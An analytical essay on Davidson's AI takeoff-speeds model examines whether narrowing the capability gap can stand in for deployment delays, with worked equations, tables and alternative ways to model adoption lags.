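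A footnote in the *Takeoff speeds report* gives a toy example in which this effect is very strong. There are 100 basic tasks, and each larger piece of work, such as giving a presentation, requires 90 of them. AI learns the tasks one by one in random order, but organisations cannot use it for a piece of work until it can do 80 of the 90. For an average piece of work, that happens when AI has learned about 89 of the 100 tasks, and AI can do the whole piece only when it has learned nearly all of them. AI therefore has almost no economic effect for most of its development, and then partial and full automation happen close together.

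How much this should narrow the gap is a matter of judgement. Davidson gives the argument a weight of 4 on a scale from 1 to 5. He gives the same weight to the argument that some kinds of task are much harder for AI than others, which suggests a gap of about five orders of magnitude. But he doesn't estimate how much smaller the difficulty of partial automation should make the gap, so we cannot tell how much wider than four orders of magnitude his best guess would have been without it. A reviewer of the draft, in *Takeoff speed report, reviewer questions*, also argued that several of Davidson's other estimates are lower bounds and that he should not have averaged them. If so, the gap was too small before he allowed for delays.

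Choosing a one-year limit also partly assumes what the model is meant to estimate, which is the speed of takeoff. If AI took many decades to get from 20% to 100% of tasks, firms would have plenty of time to reorganise and could use much weaker AI for a fifth of their work. Davidson acknowledges this but replies that in his calculations AI crosses even a large gap in less than 20 years. That is a good answer for takeoffs of a few years, but in his slowest scenarios a one-year limit is probably too strict and makes takeoff look faster than it would be.

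The definition doesn't capture all of the delay. The model assigns a task to AI as soon as AI can readily perform it, so it omits the preparation time that the definition allows. This preparation can take up to a year, which is a large part of a three-year takeoff. The definition also excludes anything that makes the actual delay longer than necessary.

### The 30% adjustment

After running the Monte Carlo simulation, Davidson adjusted the results by eye for what the model leaves out. He made takeoff about 30% longer to allow for lags in using AI for AI research, the time displaced workers need to move to other tasks, and tedious parts of AI development such as gathering data. He also added about ten percentage points to the probability of a takeoff shorter than a year, mostly because AI capabilities might jump suddenly.

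The table gives the years from 20% to 100% of tasks in the general economy. The middle column multiplies the simulation's results by 1.3.

| Percentile | Monte Carlo simulation | 30% longer | Davidson's final estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.8 | 1.0 | 0.3 |
| 20% | 1.2 | 1.6 | 0.8 |
| 50% | 2.9 | 3.8 | 3 |
| 80% | 7.6 | 9.9 | 10 |
| 90% | 12.5 | 16.3 | 20 |

The two adjustments nearly cancel at the median, so Davidson's final estimate of three years doesn't show that he allowed for delays. The extra time shows up only in the longer takeoffs.

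Davidson gives no calculation for the 30%, and since it covers several frictions, it is unclear how much of it is for deployment. A percentage is also an odd way to represent a delay, because it adds about four months to a takeoff of 1.2 years and almost four years to one of 12.5 years. If researchers need about the same time to test and install a new system in both cases, the delay should lengthen the short takeoff by a larger percentage.

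The adjustment applies to the time until AI could readily do everything, so it covers only delays that slow AI development itself. Slow adoption in hospitals and law firms mainly affects impact takeoff, for which Davidson offers only a rough guess. He assumes ordinary testing and gradual release. The estimate would need a further adjustment if an unusually cautious society held systems back for more than six months for fear of a catastrophe.

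### Trading years of delay for orders of magnitude

A little algebra explains why a smaller gap can imitate a delay at all. Suppose AI becomes able to do 20% of tasks in year A and all tasks in year B. Firms put it to use after a delay of a years in the first case and b years in the second. They therefore reach 20% deployment in year A + a and full deployment in year B + b. The time between these dates is

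(B + b) − (A + a) = (B − A) + b − a

or, in words,

impact duration = capability duration + delay at the end − delay at the start.

Impact duration here means the time deployment takes to go from 20% to 100% of tasks, which is a simpler measure than GDP growth. If we ignore feedback on AI research, a delay of constant length makes the transition start and end later by the same amount, so the impact duration stays the same. It changes only if the delay gets longer or shorter during the transition.

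In Davidson's toy calculation, AI crosses a gap of four orders of magnitude at half an order of magnitude a year, which takes 8 years. Suppose firms need five years to deploy AI that can do 20% of tasks, but only one year to deploy AI that can do all of them. The impact then takes 8 + 1 − 5 = 4 years. Without any delay, a gap of two orders of magnitude crossed at the same speed also takes 4 years. In general, a modeller who wants the right impact duration has to narrow the gap by

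speed × (delay at the start − delay at the end),

which is 0.5 × (5 − 1) = 2 orders of magnitude in this case.

Both methods put four years between 20% and full deployment, but the narrower gap reaches each point a year earlier. With an explicit delay, AI can do 20% of tasks in year 0, firms use it for 20% in year 5, and they reach full deployment in year 9. With the narrower gap, the requirement for full capability is unchanged, so AI reaches 20% in year 4 and 100% in year 8. The next table shows the years in between, using the model's own curve from effective compute to tasks and a delay that falls by half a year every year.

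| Year | Explicit delay: AI can do | Explicit delay: firms use AI for | Narrower gap: AI can do, and firms use it for |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20% | 0% | 0% |
| 4 | 56% | 9% | 20% |
| 5 | 67% | 20% | 38% |
| 6 | 78% | 38% | 56% |
| 7 | 89% | 56% | 78% |
| 8 | 100% | 78% | 100% |
| 9 | 100% | 100% | 100% |

From 20% onwards, the narrower gap gives exactly the same course of deployment as the explicit delay, but one year earlier, which is the length of the delay that remains at the end. The approximation can therefore work very well for deployment, at least while progress is steady and the delay shrinks steadily, but it works badly for capability. With the explicit delay, AI can already do two thirds of all tasks when firms start using it for a fifth of them. With the narrower gap, firms always use AI for every task it can do, and AI appears to go from 20% to full capability in four years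 instead of eight.

Progress is uneven even in Davidson's toy calculation, averaging half an order of magnitude a year. Developers can cross roughly the first order of magnitude quickly by using a larger share of the world's chips for a single training run. Open Philanthropy's edition therefore puts the time to cross a gap of two orders of magnitude at only two to three years. By the same arithmetic, a four-year takeoff would need a gap of about 2.6 orders of magnitude. How much to narrow the gap depends on the speed of progress as well as the length of the delay.

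If capability takeoff is short, the formula can also give impossible results. With the same delays and a capability takeoff of three years, the impact would take 3 + 1 − 5 = −1 year, so firms would finish deploying AI before they had used it for a fifth of their work. In practice, they would skip the weak system and install the strong one. The formula works only if the delay falls by less than one year per year.

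Delays might also grow. Davidson's guess of about three years for capability and ten for deployment implies that the delay is about seven years longer at the end than at the start. To imitate that, he would have to widen the gap. His views are still consistent, because the gap reflects only the necessary delay, which should shrink as AI gets better at fitting into existing jobs, while the resistance and caution he expects lengthen the actual delay. But the narrower gap then moves the model's impact takeoff away from the one he expects.

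### Why a narrower gap postpones full automation

The model starts from the training requirement for fully capable AI, with a best guess of 10^36 FLOP, and divides it by the gap to get the requirement for 20%-capable AI. Narrowing the gap therefore makes 20%-capable AI harder to train without changing the requirement for full capability. Early systems start helping with research later, so full automation also comes later. The reviewer found this so counterintuitive that *Takeoff speed report, reviewer questions* recommends pointing it out wherever it might come up.

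Suppose developers start at 10^30 FLOP in year 0 and progress by half an order of magnitude a year. Once people use AI that can do 20% of tasks, progress doubles to one order of magnitude a year.

| Case | AI can do 20% | AI starts to help | AI can do 100% | Capabilities takeoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gap of 4, no delay | year 4 | year 4 | year 8 | 4 years |
| Gap of 4, four-year delay | year 4 | year 8 | year 10 | 6 years |
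| Gap of 2, no delay | year 8 | year 8 | year 10 | 2 years |

Narrowing the gap withholds the help of early AI, as a real delay would, so it also pushes back the arrival date, in this example by the same amount. But the delay lengthens capabilities takeoff from four years to six, while the narrower gap shortens it to two. A modeller who checked only the arrival date would miss this difference.

The same effect explains why Davidson thinks that avoiding full automation before 2060 would probably require both a very high training requirement and a narrow gap. A narrow gap alone is not a sign of late automation. The gap may be narrow because fully capable AI is easy to train, in which case it arrives early. In the Monte Carlo simulation, low training requirements and narrow gaps tend to occur together.

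The part of the curve below 20%, which has drawn criticism, also affects how long the narrower gap postpones full automation. The code calculates the requirements for 10%, 5% and almost no automation from the same gap that separates 20% from 100%. Cutting the gap from four orders of magnitude to two raises the requirement for 20% automation 100-fold, but raises the requirement for 6% about 450-fold. In the best-guess scenario, investors wake up to AI when it could automate 6% of tasks, so they wake up later too. Some of the postponement therefore comes from less investment rather than less help from AI. This could be realistic if investors wait for AI to earn money, but it isn't the reason Davidson gives for narrowing the gap.

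One critic rewrote the code so that the requirements below 20% no longer depended on the gap between 20% and full capability. One test kept the requirement for 20% at 10^32 FLOP and set the requirement for full capability barely higher. In the original version, this change made the investor wake-up come three years later, although nothing about weak AI had changed, and full automation came a little over a year earlier. In the rewritten version, the wake-up date stayed the same and full automation came 3.4 years earlier. So about two years of the arrival date depended on how the code sets the requirements below 20%.

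This test held the 20% requirement fixed, whereas Davidson's allowance for delays holds the requirement for full capability fixed. In the rewritten code, narrowing the gap then also raises all the lower requirements, though only 100-fold. Full automation should therefore still come later, so the direction of the side effect is unchanged, but its size is uncertain.

The same critic objected that a slower takeoff brings full automation forward only if nothing else changes. Difficulty fitting AI into existing work could widen the gap and also make human researchers harder to replace. It could also rule out AI systems that are expensive to run, which would remove the option of compensating for a smaller training run by letting AI think for longer. With all three changes in the model, takeoff is slower and full automation comes later, even though fully capable AI is no harder to train. Deployment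 problems probably affect several parameters at once, so changing only the gap is an unreliable way to estimate how they affect the date of full automation.

### The case for the approximation

Narrowing the gap adds no new parameter to a model that already has many. Modelling the delay explicitly would require specifying its length for weak AI, its length for strong AI and how it changes between them, perhaps with separate values for research, chip production and the rest of the economy. The evidence for any of these numbers is poor. The gap itself is so uncertain that even a carefully estimated delay might not make the forecast much more accurate.

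The one-year limit is also part of what Davidson means by 20%-capable AI, his starting point. He wants the term to mean AI that could soon add about $10 trillion a year to world GDP. A system that needed a decade of reorganisation first would not qualify, however well it did in a demonstration. The difficulty of automating part of a job would therefore belong in the definition even if the model also had an explicit lag. Davidson still expects AI that can take over part of a job with little preparation to be somewhat easier to develop than AI that can take over all of it, so the lack of time to reorganise narrows the gap in difficulty but doesn't close it.

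The limit cannot represent delays by firms, regulators and workers after AI has met it. In *Takeoff speed report, reviewer questions*, the reviewer rated the missing lags a medium-severity problem and asked how hard it would be to model them explicitly. The reviewer accepted that a delay and a smaller gap both shorten takeoff, but suspected that its course could look completely different under the two, especially if software progress became explosive.

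## Can a smaller capability gap stand in for a delay?

Davidson expects AI research to speed up sharply once AI can do all of it. Open Philanthropy's edition of his summary gives about a 65% chance of a temporary "software-only singularity", in which AI systems improve algorithms faster and faster while running on a roughly fixed stock of chips. The unsigned objection in *Takeoff speed report, reviewer questions* uses this scenario as its test case.

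1. A deployment delay and a smaller effective FLOP gap both shorten takeoff, but takeoff may follow a completely different course under each.
2. In a singularity, the level of technology and the speed of progress go to infinity at the same moment.
3. If people always need some minimum time to put new technology to use, the speed of progress depends on older technology. The level of that older technology is still finite, so the speed is finite too.
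3. A model with a singularity therefore assumes that deployment delays shrink towards zero as AI approaches full capability.

The reviewer finds this assumption plausible, but wants Davidson to state it, defend it and explain why it would let a smaller gap approximate the delay. If he cannot do that, and has no other argument for the approximation, the reviewer thinks he should model the delays instead. The review rates three other problems as more severe, including the evidence for the size of the gap.

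### Why a fixed delay prevents infinite growth

AI's level can become infinite in a finite time if its doubling times shrink quickly enough. Suppose AI takes 12 months to double in level, then 6 months, then 3, and so on. These times add up to 24 months, so AI doubles infinitely often in that time. Now suppose researchers also need a month after each doubling to put the new AI to work. The doublings then take 13 months, 7, 4, 2.5, and so on. Each takes more than a month, so AI can't double infinitely often in a finite time.

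This is too strict, because researchers can keep improving AI while they wait for the newest system. A differential equation allows for that. Let A be the level of AI technology, starting at 1, and let it grow according to

dA/dt = A²

One factor of A stands for the existing technology that research builds on, and the other for the AI systems that do the research. Dividing by A² gives d(1/A)/dt = −1, so 1/A = 1 − t and A = 1/(1 − t). A doubles by t = 0.5, doubles again by t = 0.75 and becomes infinite at t = 1.

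With a delay of 0.25, the AI systems doing the research are those of a quarter of a unit earlier:

dA/dt = A(t) · A(t − 0.25), with A = 1 before the start

The growth rate of A is now the level of AI a quarter of a unit ago, so we can solve the equation a quarter of a unit at a time.

- Up to t = 0.25, researchers use AI from before the start. The growth rate is 1 and A = e^t, which reaches 1.28.
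- Up to t = 0.5, the growth rate is e^(t − 0.25). Adding this up gives ln A = 0.25 + e^(t − 0.25) − 1, so A reaches 1.71.
- In each later quarter, ln A rises by the area under the previous quarter's curve. The next three areas are 0.37, 0.51 and 0.79, which take A to 2.5, 4.1 and 9.1.

A cannot become infinite in any of these quarters. If its highest level in the previous quarter was M, its growth rate in the current quarter is at most M, so it grows by a factor of at most e^(0.25M). So if A was finite in one quarter, it is finite in the next. The same proof works for any fixed delay, however short.

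The table takes one unit of time to be four years, which makes the delay one year.

| Year | t | Level of AI without a delay | Level of AI with a one-year delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 0.25 | 1.3 | 1.3 |
| 2 | 0.5 | 2 | 1.7 |
| 3 | 0.75 | 4 | 2.5 |
| 4 | 1 | infinite | 4.1 |
| 5 | 1.25 | – | 9.1 |
| 6 | 1.5 | – | 41 |
| 7 | 1.75 | – | about 5,200 |
| 8 | 2 | – | about 10^75 |

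The reviewer's mathematical premise is therefore correct, at least when the delay applies to all the AI that does the research. But growth with the delay is still much faster than exponential, since the growth rate keeps rising. A level of 10^75 is technically finite, but in practice the delay has postponed the explosion by three or four years and made it start more gradually.

### What changes if growth has a limit

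No real quantity grows to infinity. The research organisation Forethought estimates, in *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, that after AI has automated AI research, software could become 6 to 16 orders of magnitude more efficient before it reaches effective limits. The Full Takeoff Model also has ceilings. In the *Takeoff speeds report*, the returns to software research start at 1.25 doublings of efficiency per doubling of cumulative research and fall steadily as software approaches its ceiling. Progress on fixed hardware accelerates only while the returns are above 1, so the acceleration would end about a fifth of the way to the ceiling, counted in orders of magnitude.

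So the model does not depend on anything becoming infinite, and a delay cannot refute it on those grounds. A delay still changes the path of growth. Suppose that growth in the example stops when AI reaches a million times its starting level. Without a delay, AI reaches ten times its starting level in year 3.6 and the limit in year 4. With a one-year delay, it reaches the same two levels in years 5.1 and 7.3. The delay therefore lengthens the climb from ten to a million times the starting level from about five months to more than two years.

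A smaller gap does not reproduce this, because although it also makes AI start to help later, the feedback loop then runs without any delay. In the example, this is roughly the same as starting the undelayed curve later. That curve has to start 3.3 years late to hit the limit in year 7.3, and AI then reaches ten times its starting level only in year 6.9. A forecaster who used this approximation would predict the end of the explosion correctly, but would place its visible beginning almost two years too late and expect only months between the two.

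This supports the reviewer's suspicion that the two methods produce different dynamics, and it does so without any appeal to infinity.

### How a singularity can survive a delay

A delay rules out a singularity only if it affects enough of the feedback loop. Suppose some of AI's contribution to research arrives immediately:

dA/dt = A(t)^1.5 · A(t − 0.25)^0.5

The delayed factor is never below 1, so A grows at least as fast as it would under dA/dt = A^1.5. The solution of that equation, 1/(1 − t/2)², becomes infinite at t = 2, so the delayed equation must reach infinity by year 8. In general, a singularity still occurs with a fixed delay if the exponent on the current level of AI is greater than 1.

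We can apply this test to Davidson's figures for software. Let S be the efficiency of software and R the cumulative research effort. If each doubling of R gives 1.25 doublings of S, then S = R^1.25, and therefore

dS/dt = 1.25 · S^0.2 · (current research effort)

If AI does all the research on a fixed stock of chips, doubling software efficiency S doubles the number of AI researchers those chips can run, so research effort is proportional to S. The total exponent on S is then 1.2, which is enough for a singularity. If the new researchers start work only after a delay, the exponent on current software is 0.2, and there is no singularity. For that exponent to exceed 1, more than 0.8 of the remaining 1.0 must take effect without delay. Doubling software efficiency would then have to increase research effort by more than 74% at once, leaving a further increase of less than 15% for later.

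Whether that is realistic depends on the kind of improvement. Labs can apply a cheaper way of running an existing model to all their copies within days. An improvement in training makes no difference to the AI researchers until a lab trains a new model with it.

A singularity can also occur despite a delay if the delay shrinks as AI improves. In the example with dA/dt = A(t) · A(t − delay), if the delay starts at one year and halves every time A doubles, A becomes infinite in about year 4.8, less than a year later than without a delay. If the delay instead halves once a year, A stays finite at every date. After ten years, for example, the delay is very short but still not zero, so the earlier proof applies with this shorter delay.

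Davidson therefore needs to assume that delays shrink because AI gets better, not just that they shrink over time. This could happen, for example, if AI systems do the installation work themselves and do it faster with each generation. Steps whose length does not depend on AI's abilities, such as a compulsory waiting period, would set a minimum delay.

### Do delays slow takeoff or speed it up?

Davidson and the reviewer appear to disagree about how delays affect takeoff. Davidson says that lags make takeoff slower, while the reviewer says that delays shorten it.

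The reviewer and Davidson have different delays in mind. The reviewer was commenting on Davidson's argument that jobs are hard to automate partially, which implies a delay that shrinks as AI improves. Davidson's point about slower takeoff applies to any delay in using AI for AI research, whether or not it shrinks.

The small calculation from Davidson's notes, in which the share u of tasks that people still do falls at a speed of 1/u, can show both effects. Going all the way from u = 1 to u = 0 takes 0.5 units of time, or 1 unit without AI's help. With a delay of 0.25, the speed depends on the AI of a quarter of a unit earlier:

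du/dt = −1/u(t − 0.25), with u = 1 before the start

- Until t = 0.25, AI gives no help yet. The speed is 1, and u falls to 0.75.
- Until t = 0.5, the speed is 1/(1.25 − t). This gives u = 0.75 + ln(1.25 − t), which falls to 0.46.
- Until t = 0.75, the speed rises from 1.33 to 2.16, and u falls to 0.05.
- AI covers the last 5% of tasks in another 0.02 units.

The whole crossing takes 0.77 units, so the delay cancels more than half of the time saved by AI's help. The speed at the end is about 2.3, whereas without the delay it would go to infinity as u approached zero.

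The next table adds a delay that shrinks as AI improves. The delay is a quarter of the share of tasks that people still do when a system comes out, so it is 0.2 for AI that can do 20% of tasks, 0.125 for AI that can do half, and zero for AI that can do all of them. Both delays apply to the wider economy as well as to AI research.

| Delay | AI can do 20% | AI can do 100% | Capabilities takeoff | People use AI for 20% | People use AI for 100% | Impact takeoff |
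|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.18 | 0.50 | 0.32 | 0.18 | 0.50 | 0.32 |
| Constant (0.25) | 0.20 | 0.77 | 0.57 | 0.45 | 1.02 | 0.57 |
| Shrinking (0.25 to 0) | 0.20 | 0.69 | 0.49 | 0.40 | 0.69 | 0.29 |

The shrinking delay lengthens capabilities takeoff, as Davidson says, from 0.32 to 0.49 units. It also shortens impact takeoff, as the reviewer says, from 0.32 to 0.29 units, so both claims can be true of the same delay. Part of the shortening happens at the end, when fully capable AI overtakes weaker systems that firms are still installing and AI use jumps from about 85% of tasks to all of them.

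A smaller capability gap shortens both the capabilities takeoff and the impact takeoff. A constant delay lengthens both, so a smaller gap can't stand in for it. A shrinking delay shortens the impact takeoff but lengthens the capabilities takeoff, so a smaller gap can approximate only its effect on impact.

The delay in this example is long. If 0.32 units correspond to Davidson's best guess of five years, then 0.25 units correspond to almost four years, a far longer delay than he expects in AI research. A delay of a few months would change the figures in the same directions, but much less.

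### What Davidson could reply

Davidson does not appear to have published a direct reply to this objection, but his writings contain several partial answers.

One is that the delays that matter most for AI progress should be short. AI research and chip production don't deal directly with customers, so he expects fewer regulations and less resistance from people who distrust AI. The reviewer similarly argues elsewhere that AI research is close to pure cognitive work, needs relatively little rearranging, and belongs to an industry with unusually good skills and incentives for removing obstacles.

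If that is right, leaving the delay out is a good approximation for much of takeoff. A delay has little effect as long as AI doesn't improve much during it. In the example with dA/dt = A², a two-week delay makes AI reach ten times its starting level only about a month later.

But AI improves quickly towards the end of takeoff. In Davidson's Monte Carlo simulation, the median doubling time of software is 2.4 years when full automation is five years away, 1.2 years when it is two years away, and 0.2 years when it is one year away. A three-month delay is therefore about a tenth of a doubling five years before full automation, and more than one doubling a year before it. Davidson also expects the first doubling after full automation to take a month or less. The argument that research delays are short is therefore weakest in the scenario the reviewer chose.

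The *Takeoff speeds report* makes the stronger assumption that laboratories can roll out better software immediately to all their existing chips, whereas new chip designs have to wait for manufacturing. By Davidson's figures, the returns to chip research are high enough to produce a singularity on their own. A doubling of research effort yields about five doublings of computation per dollar, and cognitive work makes up 70% of the effort, which gives 5 × 0.7 = 3.5, well above the threshold of 1. But he expects manufacturing delays to slow any such singularity. He therefore accepts the reviewer's reasoning for hardware, and avoids it for software only by assuming no delay.

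Another possible reply is that better AI could reduce the actual delay towards the necessary delay. This would explain why AI's impact could arrive suddenly, but it would not show that delays fall to zero. The necessary delay would remain, and Davidson's one-year limit does not imply that it shrinks further as AI improves.

Two years later, Davidson came closest to making the argument that the reviewer had asked for, in a research note for Forethought that does not mention the review, *Will the Need to Retrain AI Models from Scratch Block a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025). He considered one delay, the time it takes to train a new model. Training the best models took about three months at the time. If every generation of AI researchers had to wait three months for the next one, progress could not keep accelerating indefinitely.

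Davidson answers that laboratories can shorten training. Normally, they use a more efficient algorithm to train a better model with the same computation. They could instead train an equally good model with half the computation, and therefore in half the time. His median estimate is that software has to double about five times before the pace of software progress doubles. Training also has to become twice as fast, which requires one more doubling, for a total of about six.

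Retraining makes little difference if it means the pace of progress doubles after every six doublings of software instead of every five. With five, each doubling takes 87% as long as the one before, and infinitely many of them take 7.7 times as long as the first. With six, each takes 89% as long, and the total is 9.2 times the first. The explosion still happens but takes about 20% longer. Retraining makes a much larger difference in the extreme case where the pace would otherwise double with every doubling of software, because it raises the number of doublings needed from one to two.

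The note also includes a simulation in which training is still slow when AI suddenly takes over AI research. Laboratories then use half their computation to look for better algorithms and half to keep retraining the AI. The table shows how many months the simulated software takes to reach infinity.

| Doublings of software needed to double the pace | No retraining | Training initially takes 30 days | Training initially takes 100 days |
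|---|---|---|---|
| 4.3 | 8 | 16 | 27 |
| 3 | 5 | 10 | 16 |
| 1.5 | 1.3 | 3.2 | 4.6 |

Retraining makes the explosion two to three and a half times as long here, far more than the 20% estimate. That estimate is lower because it assumes that laboratories gradually shorten their training runs as progress speeds up, so the runs are already short when AI takes over the research. The effect of a delay therefore depends on how long the delay is when growth takes off, which a single adjustment to the capability gap cannot represent.

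Forethought presents the note as rough work. Forethought assumes that laboratories can finish a training run sooner by spreading it over more chips, and acknowledges that retraining could slow progress much more if they can't. But better prompting, better tools and cheaper ways of running a model need no retraining, so some of AI's contribution would arrive without this delay.

Davidson gives a reason why the retraining delay should shrink as AI improves. There is no comparable argument for other delays in AI research, such as the time people need to check a new system before they trust it with experiments. His argument about retraining also doesn't justify the smaller capability gap. He found out how much retraining matters by modelling it explicitly, as the reviewer had recommended for deployment delays.

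## Ways to write a delay into a forecasting model

The reviewer in *Takeoff speed report, reviewer questions* asked how difficult it would be to model deployment delays explicitly. The mathematics is fairly easy. A model without delays has one variable, A(t), for the share of tasks that AI can do. A model with an explicit delay adds a second variable, D(t), for the share of tasks that firms give to AI, and an equation linking the two. Choosing the equation is harder, because different equations can give very different forecasts even if the average delay is the same.

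The following example is simple enough to try with each equation. AI can do no tasks before year 0, when it suddenly becomes able to do 20% of them. It then gains 20 percentage points a year, so it can do all tasks from year 4. For now, deployment has no effect on AI progress.

### A fixed lag

The simplest equation is

D(t) = A(t − L)

With a fixed lag of L years, firms use AI today for the tasks it could do L years ago. If the lag is three years, they first use AI in year 3, for 20% of tasks, and reach 40% in year 4 and 100% in year 7. The deployment curve is the capability curve shifted three years later, so the transition takes as long as it would without a delay.

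To estimate the only new parameter, a researcher needs to know when AI became able to do each of several tasks and when firms began using it for that task. The second date is usually easier to find.

A fixed lag suits steps that take everyone about the same time, such as a compulsory waiting period. It describes a whole economy poorly, because it implies that every firm starts using AI for a task on the same day, when the lag ends.

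### Gradual catch-up

Alternatively, deployment can move towards capability at a speed that depends on how far behind it is:

dD/dt = (A − D)/T

With T = 3, firms close the gap at a rate of one third per year. In year 0 the gap is 20 percentage points, so AI use starts growing by 6.7 points a year. Until year 4, the solution is

D = 0.2t − 0.4 + 0.4·e^(−t/3)

which gives 51% in year 4. After that, AI has nothing left to learn, and the remaining 49% shrinks by a factor of e (about 2.7) every three years. Deployment is therefore 82% in year 7 and 93% in year 10.

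The equation is equivalent to giving each task a random delay that averages T years. With T = 3, firms adopt AI within a year for 28% of tasks but take more than nine years for 5%. Because of this spread, catch-up is ahead of the fixed lag in year 4 and behind it in year 7.

Catch-up is unrealistic at both the start and the end of deployment. It assumes that some firms start using AI as soon as it can do a task, without the necessary delay. It also never quite reaches 100% deployment, which matters a lot in a task-based model because the tasks people still do limit total output. In year 7, the guaranteed gain in output is 1/(1 − 0.82), or about 5.5, whereas with the fixed lag human labour no longer limits output.

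A modeller can correct too-fast early adoption by splitting the delay into stages. Suppose firms have to try out the AI, then connect it to their systems, then retrain their staff, and each stage is a catch-up process with T = 1 year. The average delay is still three years, but firms adopt AI within a year for only 8% of tasks, compared with 28% under a single stage.

T is the half-life (the time firms take to close half of the gap) divided by 0.69.

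### An adoption curve for each task

New technologies often spread along an S-shaped curve. A few firms try the technology, others copy them, and a few holdouts remain at the end. The Bass model, which the marketing scholar Frank Bass published in 1969, describes this with two parameters. Let F be the share of firms that use AI for a particular task u years after it became feasible:

dF/du = (p + qF)(1 − F)

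Here p is the rate at which firms adopt AI on their own initiative, and q measures how strongly they copy existing users. If q is zero, the equation becomes gradual catch-up with T = 1/p. If p is zero, it becomes the logistic curve, which needs a few initial users for others to copy.

Each task gets its own curve, which starts when AI becomes able to do the task, and deployment, D, is the weighted sum of all the curves. In the example, AI can do a fifth of the tasks in year 0 and becomes able to do the rest at an even pace over the next four years. If each task follows a logistic curve that passes 10% after 1.5 years, 50% after 3 years and 90% after 4.5 years, deployment is 39% in year 4 and 91% in year 7.

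To fit such a curve, a researcher needs adoption figures for at least two dates, and nobody has a long series of these for tasks done by AI. Sytsma (2026), in the RAND study *Decisive Economic Advantage*, uses smartphones as a stand-in. Their adoption rose from 10% to 50% in four years. A logistic curve with that slope and a starting share of 1% takes 8.4 years to reach half of all firms. With this curve, deployment in the example would be only 4% in year 4 and 19% in year 7. The starting share matters about as much as the slope, since a curve that starts at 10% reaches half of all firms in four years.

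The same smartphone data imply a T of 6.8 years in the catch-up equation, but treating the four years as a half-life gives 5.8 years. A modeller therefore can't use a parameter estimated for one equation in another.

### A lag that depends on capability

Davidson thinks delays might get shorter as AI becomes more advanced. A modeller can allow for this by giving each task a lag L(s) that depends on the year s in which AI became able to do it. Firms then start using AI for the task in year s + L(s).

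Suppose the lag in the example falls evenly from five years for the first AI systems to one year for those of year 4. The lag for systems of year s is then 5 − s years, so firms adopt them in year s + (5 − s), which is always year 5. Firms therefore use no AI until year 5 and then start using it for every task at once.

The jump occurs because every year that a task has to wait for capable AI saves a year of deployment. More generally,

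speed of deployment = speed of capability / (1 − fall in the lag per year)

If the lag falls by half a year per year, from five years to three, firms go from 20% in year 5 to 100% in year 7, twice as fast as capability did. If it falls by 0.9 years per year, they go ten times as fast as capability. If it falls by a full year per year, firms reach every level at the same moment and their speed is undefined, because the formula divides by zero.

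If the lag falls even faster, firms adopt newer AI before they have finished installing older AI. Suppose it falls from seven years to one. Tasks that AI could already do in year 0 are then automated in year 7, but tasks it could first do in year 4 are automated in year 5. Taken literally, this means that firms hand over the hardest tasks first, and people keep doing the easiest ones for two more years. That could happen if each task needs its own licence and the early applications are stuck in a slow queue. But if the newer AI can also do the older tasks, firms will abandon the unfinished installation. D should then be the share of tasks covered by the best system that firms have had time to install, and it again jumps from zero to 100% in year 5.

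Whether such a jump is realistic depends on whether firms already installing AI benefit from later improvements. The formula fixes each delay on the day the AI comes out. Suppose instead that firms complete a share 1/L of the installation work per year, where L is the lag for the best AI available then. Firms that start in year 0, when the lag is five years, speed up as AI improves and finish in year 3.2. Total deployment is 66% in year 4 and reaches 100% in year 5, with no jump at the end. This version seems more plausible if AI helps to install itself, while the original fits delays that better AI can't shorten once they have begun.

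The table compares the four equations, using the original version of the falling lag.

| Year | AI can do | Fixed lag of 3 years | Catch-up, T = 3 | S-curve for each task | Lag falling from 5 years to 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| 2 | 60% | 0% | 21% | 6% | 0% |
| 3 | 80% | 20% | 35% | 19% | 0% |
| 4 | 100% | 40% | 51% | 39% | 0% |
| 5 | 100% | 60% | 65% | 59% | 100% |
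| 6 | 100% | 80% | 75% | 77% | 100% |
| 7 | 100% | 100% | 82% | 91% | 100% |
| 10 | 100% | 100% | 93% | 100% | 100% |

The average delay is about three years in the first three cases and 3.4 years in the last, yet deployment in year 4 ranges from zero to 51%. To forecast deployment, a modeller therefore needs to know how much delays vary between firms and tasks, and whether they shrink as AI improves, as well as the average delay. The capability-dependent lag is the hardest to estimate because it requires delays for both weak and strong AI, and nobody can observe delays for strong AI yet.

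### Where a lag would enter the Full Takeoff Model

Each of the Full Takeoff Model's three production functions takes a level of automation as an input, according to *Description of the Full Takeoff Model*. That level currently follows what AI can do. A modeller could replace it with D and choose a different lag for each function.

As an invented example, suppose the lag is six months in software research, one year in chip research and three years in the rest of the economy. In year 4, software researchers would use AI for 90% of their tasks, chip researchers for 80% and other firms for 40%. Under the rule that automating a share x of tasks multiplies output by at least 1/(1 − x), AI would multiply output by at least 10 in software research, 5 in chip research and about 1.7 in the rest of the economy.

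The lags in software and chip research would slow AI progress directly, while the lag in goods and services would slow it by reducing the money available for chips and training runs.

The modeller would also have to decide what prompts investors to invest more. If investors wait until firms actually use AI for 6% of tasks, rather than until AI could automate that many, the lag in goods and services also delays the increase in investment. The modeller could also add a catch-up equation for labour, so that displaced workers move to other tasks gradually.

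Anyone who adds these lags should remove the corresponding part of Davidson's 30% adjustment, or the same delays would count twice. The new lags should also include the preparation time that his definition of "readily" allows.

The Full Takeoff Model already includes several delays of this kind, although none of them applies to the deployment of AI.

- **New chips.** A fixed lag separates a chip design from its commercial release. The best guess is one year, which averages over designs that existing factories can produce almost immediately and designs that need a new factory. The cautious setting is 2.5 years, roughly the time it takes to build one.
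- **The stock of chips.** In the *Takeoff speeds report*, the world's computing power next year equals this year's computing power plus that of newly bought chips. If purchases have long grown at 20% a year and suddenly start growing at 40%, the growth of the total stock takes about 2.7 years to get halfway from the old rate to the new one. Davidson finds that this makes takeoff slightly slower.
- **Research.** Hardware progress depends on all the research done so far, so extra spending takes time to have an effect. If annual spending switches from 5% growth to 17%, cumulative spending grows by more than 10% a year only after about eight years, as Open Philanthropy's edition explains.

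Adding a deployment lag would therefore extend a method that Davidson already uses.

### The computational burden

A program with a fixed lag has to store past values of A. If it calculates ten steps per year, a three-year lag requires the last 30 values. The modeller also has to specify what AI could do in the period before the simulation starts, and has to keep the steps short, because a one-month lag disappears in a model with one-year steps.

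Catch-up calculates the next value of D from the current one, without using earlier values. The Full Takeoff Model would therefore need one extra variable for each of its three production functions, or nine in total if each delay had three stages.

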